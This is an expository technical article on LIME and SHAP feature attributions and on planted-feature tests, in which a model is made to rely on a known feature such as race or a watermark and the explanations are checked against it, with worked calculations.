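# Do SHAP and LIME reveal a biased feature deliberately planted in a classifier?

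## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

LIME and SHAP are widely used methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Both give each part of an input a number for how far that part pushed the model's output up or down. People use these numbers, among other things, to look for dependences that a model should not have, such as on a person's race or on a mark that one hospital's equipment leaves on its X-rays. For most models, it is hard to tell whether LIME and SHAP find such dependences, because nobody knows what those models depend on. Some researchers therefore plant a dependence in a model and check whether the explanation shows it.

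A *classifier* is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, a classifier might predict whether a defendant will reoffend from a table row with four columns: age, number of prior convictions, severity of the charge, and race. Each column is a *feature*. In a text the features are words, and in an image they are pixels or patches of pixels. The classifier bases its yes-or-no answer on a probability, $f(x)$ for a defendant $x$, and LIME and SHAP explain this probability. An *attribution* is a score for how much one feature contributed to one prediction, so another defendant would get different scores from the same model. In an invented example, one defendant's probability is 0.7, against an average of 0.4, and the attributions might be +0.20 for prior convictions, +0.08 for age, −0.03 for severity of the charge and +0.05 for race.

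In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the features, so anyone can read the weight on race directly, but a deep neural network has no such weight. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish models with built-in explainability from methods applied after training. LIME and SHAP are in the second group and produce *post-hoc explanations*, which leave the model unchanged. In their general form, they are also model-agnostic, meaning that they only need to send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Mumuni and Mumuni note in passing that a post-hoc explanation may not reflect how the model actually made a prediction.

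### LIME: a straight line near one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The method rests on the assumption that even a very complicated $f$ may be roughly linear close to one input, so a small linear model can approximate it there. For our defendant, the procedure works as follows.

1. LIME makes altered copies of the defendant's row, 5,000 by default. In each copy some features keep their value and others lose it. A string of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which features survived.
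2. It sends every copy $z$ to the classifier and records the probability $f(z)$.
3. It gives each copy a weight, larger for copies closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros.
5. It reports the coefficients of $g$, or the largest few of them, as the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole thing as one minimisation:

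$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $G$ is the set of simple models on offer, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For linear models $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ the loss is a weighted squared error, and the weights come from an exponential kernel:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

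$D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ is a width that sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. In the original paper, $\Omega$ allows at most $K$ features to have non-zero coefficients. LIME picks the $K$ features with Lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refits those $K$ by ordinary least squares. This limit matters when searching for a particular feature, because a feature that isn't selected gets no score.

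### What it means to alter a table, a text or an image

The formula leaves open what it is for a feature to "lose" its value, and LIME's answer differs by type of data.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes LIME's default method for numeric columns. LIME cuts each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For every copy, it picks a random bin in each column and draws a value from a bell curve truncated to that bin. The feature counts as "on" if the copy lands in the same bin as the defendant. The coefficient therefore applies to a range, such as "age between 22 and 27", rather than to age in general. A categorical column like race has no bins. According to the documentation in LIME's source file, *lime tabular*, the code draws a category according to its frequency in the training data and counts the feature as "on" if the category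 matches the defendant's.

LIME draws each column independently, so the copies lose any correlation between columns, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out. Even if age and prior convictions rise together in the real data, some copies will be nineteen-year-olds with fifteen convictions. The classifier's output for such people may be nearly arbitrary, but the linear model still has to fit it. An advantage of the independence is that a column the classifier ignores gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise, which Garreau and von Luxburg prove for LIME on numeric columns without feature selection. This holds even for an ignored column that closely tracks one the classifier uses, because the copies break the link between them.

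LIME alters a text by deleting words. For a document with $d$ distinct words, it draws a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, picks $s$ of those words at random and removes every occurrence of each (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) instead replaces each removed word with a placeholder for an unknown word.

For images, LIME first splits the picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and then blanks out a random selection. Ribeiro and colleagues turned the blanked patches grey. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the software now fills each one with its own average colour by default, though the user can choose a fixed colour such as black. If a patch is already one flat colour, filling it with its average changes nothing, so the classifier's output stays the same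 and LIME has nothing to attribute to the patch, however heavily the classifier relies on it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the related example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No combination of present and absent patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

### How local is local?

The kernel is meant to make LIME's explanation local, but in practice it can give substantial weight to copies that are very different from the defendant. For tabular data, a copy's weight depends only on how many of its columns fall outside the defendant's bins. Garreau and von Luxburg write the weight as $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$ for $m$ such columns and give the default width as $\nu = \sqrt{0.75d}$, where $d$ is here the number of columns. A copy that matches the defendant in no column has $m = d$ and a weight of $\exp(-2/3)$, or about 0.51, which is roughly half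 the weight of a copy that matches in every column.

LIME's text version weights copies more strictly, using the cosine distance between a copy's ones and zeros and a string of all ones. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. At the default width, a copy missing half its distinct words has a weight of about 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has a weight of about 0.02.

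Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width of the neighbourhood, and the choice can change the sign of a coefficient as well as its size. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, so a user who sees only the default output would take "came" as evidence for the class, without knowing that a narrower neighbourhood reverses the sign.

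Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limitation. The model may be highly nonlinear even close to the input, in which case no linear explanation will be accurate. They suggest measuring how well $g$ fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. This check is sensible, but its value depends on how informative the copies are.

### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the observation that LIME and several other methods all produce an explanation of the same form, a linear function of on/off switches:

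$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z'_i$$

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) differs from other methods in how it sets the attributions, $\phi_i$. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Here the features are the participants and the prediction is the proceeds.

The rule needs a number $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of features: roughly, what the model would output if it had only the features in $S$ to go on. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

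$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins a set that lacks it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the fraction in front as the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ if the features arrive in random order. The sum is therefore the average change in output when race is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the defendant's columns one at a time. Four columns have 24 orders and 16 subsets, but twenty columns have over a million subsets, which is why nobody computes the sum directly for large inputs.

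### The background distribution

A classifier with four input columns will not accept three, so SHAP has to put something in the place of the features outside $S$. The usual practice is to keep the defendant's own values for the features in $S$, borrow the other values from a *background distribution*, typically a sample of rows from the training data, and average the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{background}}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

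where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. For an image or a text the background may shrink to a single reference input, such as a blurred version of the picture.

SHAP's attributions depend on the choice of background, sometimes completely. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs. A courtroom version would output 1 for defendants who are under 25 and have a prior conviction, and 0 for everyone else. If a defendant who meets both conditions is compared with a background person who meets neither, age and prior conviction each get ½, because neither raises the output without the other. If the background person is also under 25 but has no prior conviction, the prior conviction gets 1 and age gets 0. Sarpong and Commey conclude that both answers are correct, for different comparisons, and that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. A SHAP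 score is therefore incomplete unless the background is stated.

Another definition of $v(S)$, which causes more problems, averages the model's output only over people who share the defendant's known values: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The background average instead takes the missing values from anyone in the background. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional average, then approximate it with the simpler background average by assuming that the features are independent.

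### What Shapley values guarantee

Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an attribution should have. *Local accuracy* requires the attributions and the base value $\phi_0$ to sum to the prediction. In the invented example, 0.4 plus the four scores equals 0.7. *Missingness* requires a feature that is absent from the input to receive zero attribution. *Consistency* requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, its score must not fall. They prove that, for a given definition of an absent feature, Shapley values are the only attributions of the linear form above with all three properties. Because local accuracy fixes the total, excess credit for one feature must be offset by a shortfall elsewhere, which matters when looking for a biased feature.

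One of Shapley's axioms bears even more directly on bias audits. It assigns zero credit to a dummy, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define as a feature that never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features take. The axiom holds with the background average but can fail with the conditional average, because a dummy can carry information about features the model uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example in which two columns always agree and the model copies one of them, yet the conditional average gives the unused column half the credit.

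Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing on real data. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and the conditional version still gave those seven non-zero attributions. They also describe an extreme case, in which no other row in the training data shares any of a person's values. The conditional version, applied directly to those data, then splits the credit equally among all features, regardless of what the model computes. They point out that in a fairness check, a model that doesn't use race could still show a sizeable score for race, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that it discriminates.

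Janzing and colleagues argue that the background average is the right definition, rather than a second-best approximation. They reason that explaining an algorithm means asking how its output changes when someone sets its inputs, and setting one input does not change the others, however strongly they are correlated in the world. As with LIME's copies, the objection is that the borrowed values produce combinations that never occur, and the model's behaviour on them may be of little interest. Janzing and colleagues' argument seems stronger for the narrow question of whether a model uses a given column. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, uses the background average by default.

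### Kernel SHAP: Shapley values by regression

Lundberg and Lee found that the Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression, much like the one inside LIME. Kernel SHAP draws strings of ones and zeros, fills the "off" features from the background, queries the model and fits a linear function to the outputs. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's kernel with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

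where $|z'|$ is the number of features left on. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off. In practice this pins the fit at both ends: $\phi_0$ must equal the average output over the background, and the whole sum must equal $f(x)$, which is local accuracy again. Over all $2^d$ strings the regression returns the exact Shapley values. With a sample of strings it returns an estimate.

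With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a string with one or nine features on, and about 0.0014 to a string with five on. It therefore relies mostly on inputs that are nearly intact or nearly empty, while LIME's text kernel gives almost no weight to the nearly empty ones. Lundberg and Lee regard LIME's kernel as a heuristic and show that it violates local accuracy, consistency or both. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values in reasonable time.

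### Faithfulness and plausibility

This mathematics doesn't establish that the scores mean what people take them to mean. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that SHAP describes a value in a game with features as players, and that interpreting this value as "importance" needs justification.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, from *plausibility*, how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example close to the case of a planted bias, in which a judge sees a recidivism prediction with an explanation and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation lists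 prior convictions but the model relied on race, the judge is worse off than with no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps this distinction and adds *utility*, which is whether an explanation helps someone do a task.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot be asked to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing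 to do with the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Explanations simplify, so every method will fail on some input, and a single counterexample is easy to find. Users need to know how often a method fails, and on which models and inputs.

### Why ordinary models offer no ground truth

Measuring how often an explanation is right requires the *ground truth*, meaning the features that the model really uses. Nobody has this for an ordinary model. Zhou and colleagues explain why with an example about X-rays. A general hospital and a cancer centre both contribute images to a training set, and the cancer centre puts a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Most of the cancer cases come from the cancer centre, so the timestamp predicts cancer. A model trained on these images might rely on the timestamp, or it might rely entirely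 on the tissue, as a doctor would. An attribution method should highlight the timestamp only if the model relies on it. But looking at the data doesn't reveal which features the model relies on, so it can't show whether the attribution is correct.

Comparing the highlights with a doctor's opinion has the same problem. A doctor and a model can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, so, as Zhou and colleagues say, agreement with the doctor supports only the explanation's plausibility.

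LIME's best-known success story can't be fully checked against what the classifier actually used. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen, and LIME showed it relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either topic. This is believable because "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. But the counts show only that the classifier could benefit from using the word, not how much it did. If LIME had left out "Posting", nobody would have known it was missing. Researchers have devised proxies for faithfulness that apply to ordinary models, but Sun points out that these proxies rely on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

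The *planted-feature test* avoids this problem. The experimenter first makes a model depend on one chosen feature, either by writing the rule directly or by altering the training data so that no model can score well without that feature, and then runs LIME or SHAP. The *planted feature* can be race in the recidivism table, a watermark on the X-ray or a made-up word in a text. The experimenter can then check the explanation against the feature the model is known to use. If the model uses only race, race should come first in the explanation, and a high score for age is a *false alarm*. The experimenter does not have to choose between LIME's and SHAP's definitions of an attribution because, as Zhou and colleagues remark, an explanation that highlights features the model completely ignores is bad under either.

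## How a feature is planted and the model's reliance on it is proved

A planted-feature test depends on evidence that the model uses the planted feature. Suppose an experimenter trains a recidivism model on data in which race decides the outcome, and LIME's explanations leave race out. Either LIME is wrong or the model never learned to use race. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this ambiguity the blame problem and argues that it affects every common way of evaluating such explanations except comparison with models simple enough to read.

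### Writing the rule by hand

The surest way to know what a model does is to write its rule by hand. For tabular data, one line of code can predict reoffending if the race column has a certain value and no reoffending otherwise. No other column can affect the output. LIME and Kernel SHAP are model-agnostic, so they work on this rule exactly as they would on a trained model.

Experimenters can also write a rule into a neural network by choosing its weights. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, provide networks of this kind for tables, with rules that range from a weighted sum to a logical AND or OR. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built an image classifier that counts the pixels of certain colours and names the most common one. Its parts are ReLU units, which pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. For whole numbers $x$ and $N$, the expression

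$$I_{>N}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-N) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-N-1)\bigr)$$

equals 1 if $x$ is greater than $N$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}(x)$ from $I_{>N-1}(x)$ therefore gives 1 only when $x$ is exactly $N$. Three such detectors, for a pixel's red, green and blue values, recognise one colour, and later layers add up the matches. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, yet its makers know which pixels matter, and that they all matter equally.

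A hand-written network may not behave like a trained one, especially on the strange inputs that LIME and SHAP create. Zhang and colleagues imitate a trained network's behaviour on such inputs by adding parts that respond erratically to unfamiliar colours. Even so, they treat their networks only as a sanity check, which can show that a method fails on some models of that type but not that it works on trained ones.

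### Altering the training data

To test explanations of a trained classifier, the experimenter changes its training data. Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, changed only the labels. In their illustration, every product review that mentions cotton candy gets a positive label, even one complaining that the cotton candy ruined the writer's day. In the experiments, they picked two words at random and gave every training review containing both the label that was rarer among those reviews. They scored explanations only on test reviews whose label the rule had reversed, because the two words are most likely to be the reason for the prediction in those reviews.

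Other experimenters add something to the input. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, worked with film reviews and online comments. They copied random texts, inserted one of two made-up words into each copy, and set the copy's label according to the word, whatever the text said. Adding these copies to the originals enlarged the training data by 20%. In a harder version, the made-up word determined the label only if a third word was also present. In another, both words appeared and their order determined the label.

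For images, the artefact is usually a visible mark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, which tied the mark to the class more loosely, as is often the case in real data.

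### Why a perfect correlation is not enough

As with the timestamp on the X-rays, a classifier may ignore an artefact, even one that matches the label in every training image. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with planted objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A test that required explanations to highlight both objects would have penalised a correct explanation. This is an example of the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models use different information.

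Zhou and colleagues raise this objection against two earlier benchmarks. In one of them, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. Their classifier scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, and they assumed that an ideal explanation would give the background all the credit. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, it did well on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on the two together. The 97% score therefore shows that the background was enough for the classifier, but not that the classifier ignored the animal when there was one.

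The other benchmark is harder to dismiss because Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, claim only that an object matters more to one model than to another. They pasted objects into photographs of scenes, then trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. On photographs without the objects, the first classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to chance, while the second's rose slightly.

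Zhou and colleagues object to a further set of models, scene classifiers trained on data in which, for example, every bamboo forest contains a dog and no other scene does. The dog predicts "bamboo forest" perfectly, but so does the bamboo, so the classifier could ignore the dog. Yang and Kim had checked this by removing the dog. Accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%, which suggests that the classifier used the dog to some extent but mostly did not need it. Zhou and colleagues answer that such checks use pictures unlike the training data, so it is unclear how much of a drop comes from the missing feature and how much from the unfamiliar picture.

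The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues contains the closest thing to a reply from the criticised teams. It credits Zhou and colleagues with a way of controlling what a model depends on and describes the two sets of findings as consistent. It measures reliance by adding the artefact to images instead of removing the rest of the picture.

Some newer benchmarks still assume that the model relies on the intended feature. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses circles, squares and triangles on unrelated backgrounds, and says that one can "reasonably assume" that the model relies on the shapes. It seems fair to rule out the backgrounds, since they carry no information about the class. But a network might recognise a square by its corners, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and an explanation that highlighted only the corners would then be correct but still score lower.

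### Label reassignment

Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by making the other features less predictive of the label. The procedure for a task with two classes is as follows.

1. Keep each image's original label with probability $r$, and flip it otherwise.
2. Insert the artefact according to the new label, for example a watermark on every image that is now positive.
3. Train a classifier on these images, and measure its accuracy on test images treated in the same way.

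A classifier that ignores the watermark can at best work out the original label. If it answers with that label, it is right with probability $r$, and if it answers with the opposite label, it is right with probability $1-r$. Its expected accuracy therefore cannot exceed

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

A classifier whose expected accuracy is above the bound must be using the watermark. With more than two classes, the bound is the largest probability that the procedure turns one label into another.

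At $r = 0.5$, the labels are coin flips and nothing in the original image helps. A classifier that ignored the watermark could still do well on a small test set by luck, but the chance is easy to calculate. With 200 test images, 95% accuracy means at least 190 correct answers, and the probability of that many from guessing is

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200} \binom{200}{n}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{200} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-44}.$$

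Even at $r = 0.8$, where the original image is worth up to 80% accuracy, the probability is only about one in a billion.

A classifier that passes the bound at $r = 0.8$ must use the watermark, but it may also use the rest of the image. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate how much credit the watermark should get, using Shapley's rule to divide the classifier's accuracy between the watermark and the rest of the image. For a perfect classifier, the watermark's share is at least $1.5 - r$. That is all of the credit at $r = 0.5$, at least 70% at $r = 0.8$ and at least half at $r = 1$, where the labels are untouched. An explanation that gives the watermark 75% would be wrong at $r = 0.5$ but acceptable at $r = 0.8$.

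At $r = 0.5$, the model's reliance on the watermark is certain, but the classifier has nothing else to learn. A real diagnostic model that relies on a timestamp would probably also have learned something about tumours. An explanation method that finds the watermark in this classifier could therefore miss the timestamp among the diagnostic model's genuine signals.

### Other evidence of reliance

Bastings and colleagues keep the original task and still get strong evidence that the classifier relies on the planted feature. On a test set where every text contains inserted words, they require a classifier trained on the altered data to score close to 100% and one trained only on the original data to score 50%. Across all their datasets and types of shortcut, the classifiers trained on altered data never scored below 99.7%, and the others all scored 50%. As in Zhou and colleagues' argument, the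 inserted words decide the label at random in these texts, so the rest of the text can't predict it better than chance. But the classifiers trained on altered data also had to handle ordinary texts, on which their average accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Sippy and colleagues checked how often the classifier's prediction agreed with the staining rule on reviews that contained the chosen words. They required 90% agreement and got 95% on average. This is weaker evidence, since a classifier can agree with the rule for other reasons. They therefore also stained logistic regression models and decision trees, which people can read directly, and found that the stained words were always the most important. This makes it more likely that models people can't read also learn to rely on the stained words, but doesn't prove it.

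The spurious score, which Adebayo and colleagues define in their 2022 study, comes from changing the input and watching the prediction. Take the images that the model does not assign to the artefact's class, add the artefact to each, and count how many move into that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{artefact's class after adding it} \mid \text{another class before}).$$

If adding the hospital tag to 100 X-rays of older patients changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for every artefact and every class. Normal models are also useful, because any credit an explanation gives to the tag in them is almost entirely a false alarm. A high score shows that the tag can override the rest of the image, but not that the model ignores the rest. Adebayo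 and colleagues' ideal explanation nevertheless gives all the credit to the tag.

If the artefact only partly matches the label, experimenters can remove the correlation and check whether performance falls. Clark and colleagues measured the probability that a classifier ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. This probability fell from 0.92 to 0.79 for classifiers trained on the uneven watermarks when the watermark became equally common in both classes. Classifiers trained with equally common watermarks stayed at 0.89 on both kinds of test data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a coloured patch in the corner of some dog images. As the share of patched dogs in the training data rose, accuracy fell on ships with the patch and on dogs without it, so the experimenters could control how strongly the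 model relied on the patch.

*UNMASK* (2026) applies a related check to cues that are already in a text dataset. It takes texts that contain a cue but whose true label differs from the one the cue suggests, and tests whether the classifier predicts the cue's label more often for them than for texts without the cue. A higher rate suggests, but does not prove, that the classifier relies on the cue, because texts that share a cue may also share other things. *UNMASK* uses this check to choose which cues to put through a more demanding test on rewritten texts.

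### Features that stand in for the planted one

When two words are closely linked, a classifier's agreement with a staining rule is weak evidence of which one it uses. If "cotton" and "candy" always appear together, a model trained on a stain for "cotton" may use "candy" instead and make the same predictions. The test would then penalise an explanation that correctly named "candy". The same could happen with tabular data if a model that was supposed to depend on race learned to use postcode.

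Sippy and colleagues respond by repeating the experiment with many randomly chosen stains and using the scores only to compare explanation methods with one another. In the worst case they consider, another word is perfectly correlated with the stained word. A single run then has a 25% chance that the first method selects the other word while the second selects the stained word, which makes the first look worse for no good reason. The chance that this happens in every one of $n$ runs is $1/4^n$, or about one in a thousand for the five runs they did with each model and dataset.

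That figure understates the problem, because a method can end up behind without losing every run. On the same assumptions, luck alone would put one of two equally good methods ahead after five runs about three times in four. Averaging eventually removes the problem, but takes many more runs than $1/4^n$ suggests. In practice the twins were far from perfect. The highest correlation between any two words was 0.62 in the film reviews, 0.60 in the phone reviews and 0.38 in the book reviews.

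Bastings and colleagues criticise data staining because it gives no strong guarantee that the stained words are the classifier's most important clues. Their made-up words largely avoid this problem. These words occur nowhere in the original data and the experimenter inserts them into random texts, so no natural word gives the classifier the same clue.

### When the model uses an absence

A classifier can also rely on the absence of an artefact. Zhou and colleagues imagine a dataset in which positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A classifier could use only the top edge and predict "negative" whenever there is no watermark there. The correct explanation of a negative prediction would then highlight an empty strip at the top of the image, and a test that accepts only the bottom watermark would mark that explanation as wrong.

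They therefore score explanations against a larger area. The *effective region* of a manipulation $m_l$ is the set of features that it changes in an image $x$, written $\phi_l(x)$, and the *joint effective region* combines the regions of all the manipulations in the experiment:

$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x).$$

In the example, the joint effective region consists of both edges. If only positive images get a watermark, the joint effective region of a negative image is the place where the watermark would have been.

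The joint effective region must also contain everything that reveals the artefact. Zhou and colleagues point out that cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, which still reveals that a dog was there. An explanation that traces the outline of the hole may therefore be highlighting the dog's shape, even though a benchmark would count those pixels as background.

The mix of data in Bastings and colleagues' single-word test rules out the possibility that the classifier relies on a word's absence. A classifier that learned only the made-up word for "positive" and called every other text negative would misclassify ordinary positive reviews. One that learned only that word but judged the other texts by their sentiment would get about half of the texts with the "negative" word wrong. The reported accuracy is too high for either classifier.

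### Scoring the explanation

After establishing that the model relies on the planted feature, the experimenter measures how well the explanation reveals this. With one planted feature, the simplest measure is the share of inputs for which the explanation ranks that feature first. Bastings and colleagues generalise this to $k$ planted words with *precision at $k$*, the proportion of the explanation's top $k$ words that are planted, averaged over all texts. They also report the *mean rank*, how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find every planted word. Sippy and colleagues use *recall within a budget*, the proportion of the planted words that appear in the explanation's top $b$ words, for values of $b$ from one to five.

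These scores use only the order of the features. For images, Zhou and colleagues use the percentage of attribution that falls on the planted region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $D$ is the number of features. Because the formula ignores signs, a watermark can get the maximum score even if the explanation wrongly presents it as evidence against the predicted class. Bastings and colleagues, by contrast, rank words that support the prediction first.

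The scores can make the same explanation look quite different. In an invented example, a 20-word text contains two planted words. The explanation ranks one first, with an attribution of 0.30, and the other sixth, with 0.05. The absolute attributions of all 20 words add up to 1.

| Score | This explanation | Average for a random explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted word ranked first | Yes | 10% of the time |
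| Precision at 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Rank needed to find both words | 6 | 14 |
| Recall within a budget of 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Attribution on planted words | 35% | 10% |

This explanation ranks a planted word first, which may be enough for someone who wants to know whether anything is wrong with the model. Someone who needs the whole rule would have to read down to the sixth word and couldn't know when to stop.

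For images, the attribution percentage has the advantage of relying only on what label reassignment proves. High accuracy at $r = 0.5$ shows that the classifier uses something inside the joint effective region, but not that it uses every pixel there. An explanation that puts all its attribution on one corner of the watermark still scores 100%, which is correct if the classifier uses only that corner.

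The percentage has to be compared with the size of the region, because a random explanation would give about 5% to a watermark that covers 5% of the image. Clark and colleagues therefore divide the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, which gives a ratio of about 1 by chance. They also calculate this ratio for classifiers trained on images in which the watermark was equally common in both classes, or absent. If the explanations of those classifiers highlight the watermark just as strongly, a high ratio for the classifier that relies on it is not evidence that the explanation detected the reliance.

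## What theory predicts for a model that uses one feature

When a model follows a simple known rule, the output of SHAP and LIME can be worked out by hand. If the rule depends on one binary column, both methods rank that column first. The predictions are less reassuring when the table contains another column correlated with it, or when the rule combines two columns.

### One binary feature

Take a recidivism model that outputs 1 for defendants with a 1 in the race column and 0 for everyone else, so that $f(x) = x_1$. Suppose that 51.4% of the people in the background distribution have a 1 in that column, and that the defendant does too. With no columns revealed, the average output is 0.514. Revealing race raises it to 1, whichever columns SHAP has revealed already, and revealing any other column leaves it where it was. Race therefore gets

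$$\phi_1 = 1 - 0.514 = 0.486$$

and every other column gets 0. For a defendant with a 0 in the race column, race gets −0.514.

The model outputs 1 for exactly those of LIME's copies whose race still matches the defendant's, so the line $g(z') = z'_1$ fits every copy perfectly, with a coefficient of 1 for race and 0 for everything else. In a four-column table, the software's coefficient for race is about a thousandth too low. According to the LIME documentation, the software uses ridge regression by default, which pulls coefficients slightly towards zero.

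LIME and SHAP give the same ranking, but their numbers differ because they make different comparisons. LIME compares the defendant with people of the other race, while SHAP compares the defendant with a background sample that may include many people of the same race. If 95% of that sample shared the defendant's race, SHAP would give race only 0.05, although changing it would still reverse the prediction. That would be enough to rank race first in a one-feature model, but might not be in a model that also used age.

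### A second feature that tracks the first

Now add a postcode column, also coded 0 or 1, that agrees with race for 90% of people. Both columns are balanced, and the model still ignores postcode. LIME and the background average give postcode 0, because they draw its replacement values without regard to race. The conditional average instead treats postcode as evidence about race. Among people with a 1 for postcode, 90% have a 1 for race, so revealing postcode first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves only 0.1 for race. Averaging over the two orders gives

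$$\phi_{\text{race}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.9)\bigr] = 0.3, \qquad \phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.9-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.2.$$

The same calculation gives the scores for the other cases. Each cell lists the race score, then the postcode score, for a defendant whose race is coded as 1.

| Postcode | SHAP, background average | SHAP, conditional average | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to race | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 |
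| Agrees for 90%, including this defendant | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 0 |
| Agrees for 90%, but not for this defendant | 0.5, 0 | 0.7, −0.2 | 1, 0 |
| Always agrees | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0 |

In a planted-feature test, any nonzero score for postcode is a false alarm. But an unused column like postcode can at most tie with race here, because revealing race brings the expected output to exactly 1, whatever SHAP has already revealed, and no other column can take it higher. Unused columns can still make race's score smaller. With ten perfect copies of race in the table, race and each copy would get about 0.045.

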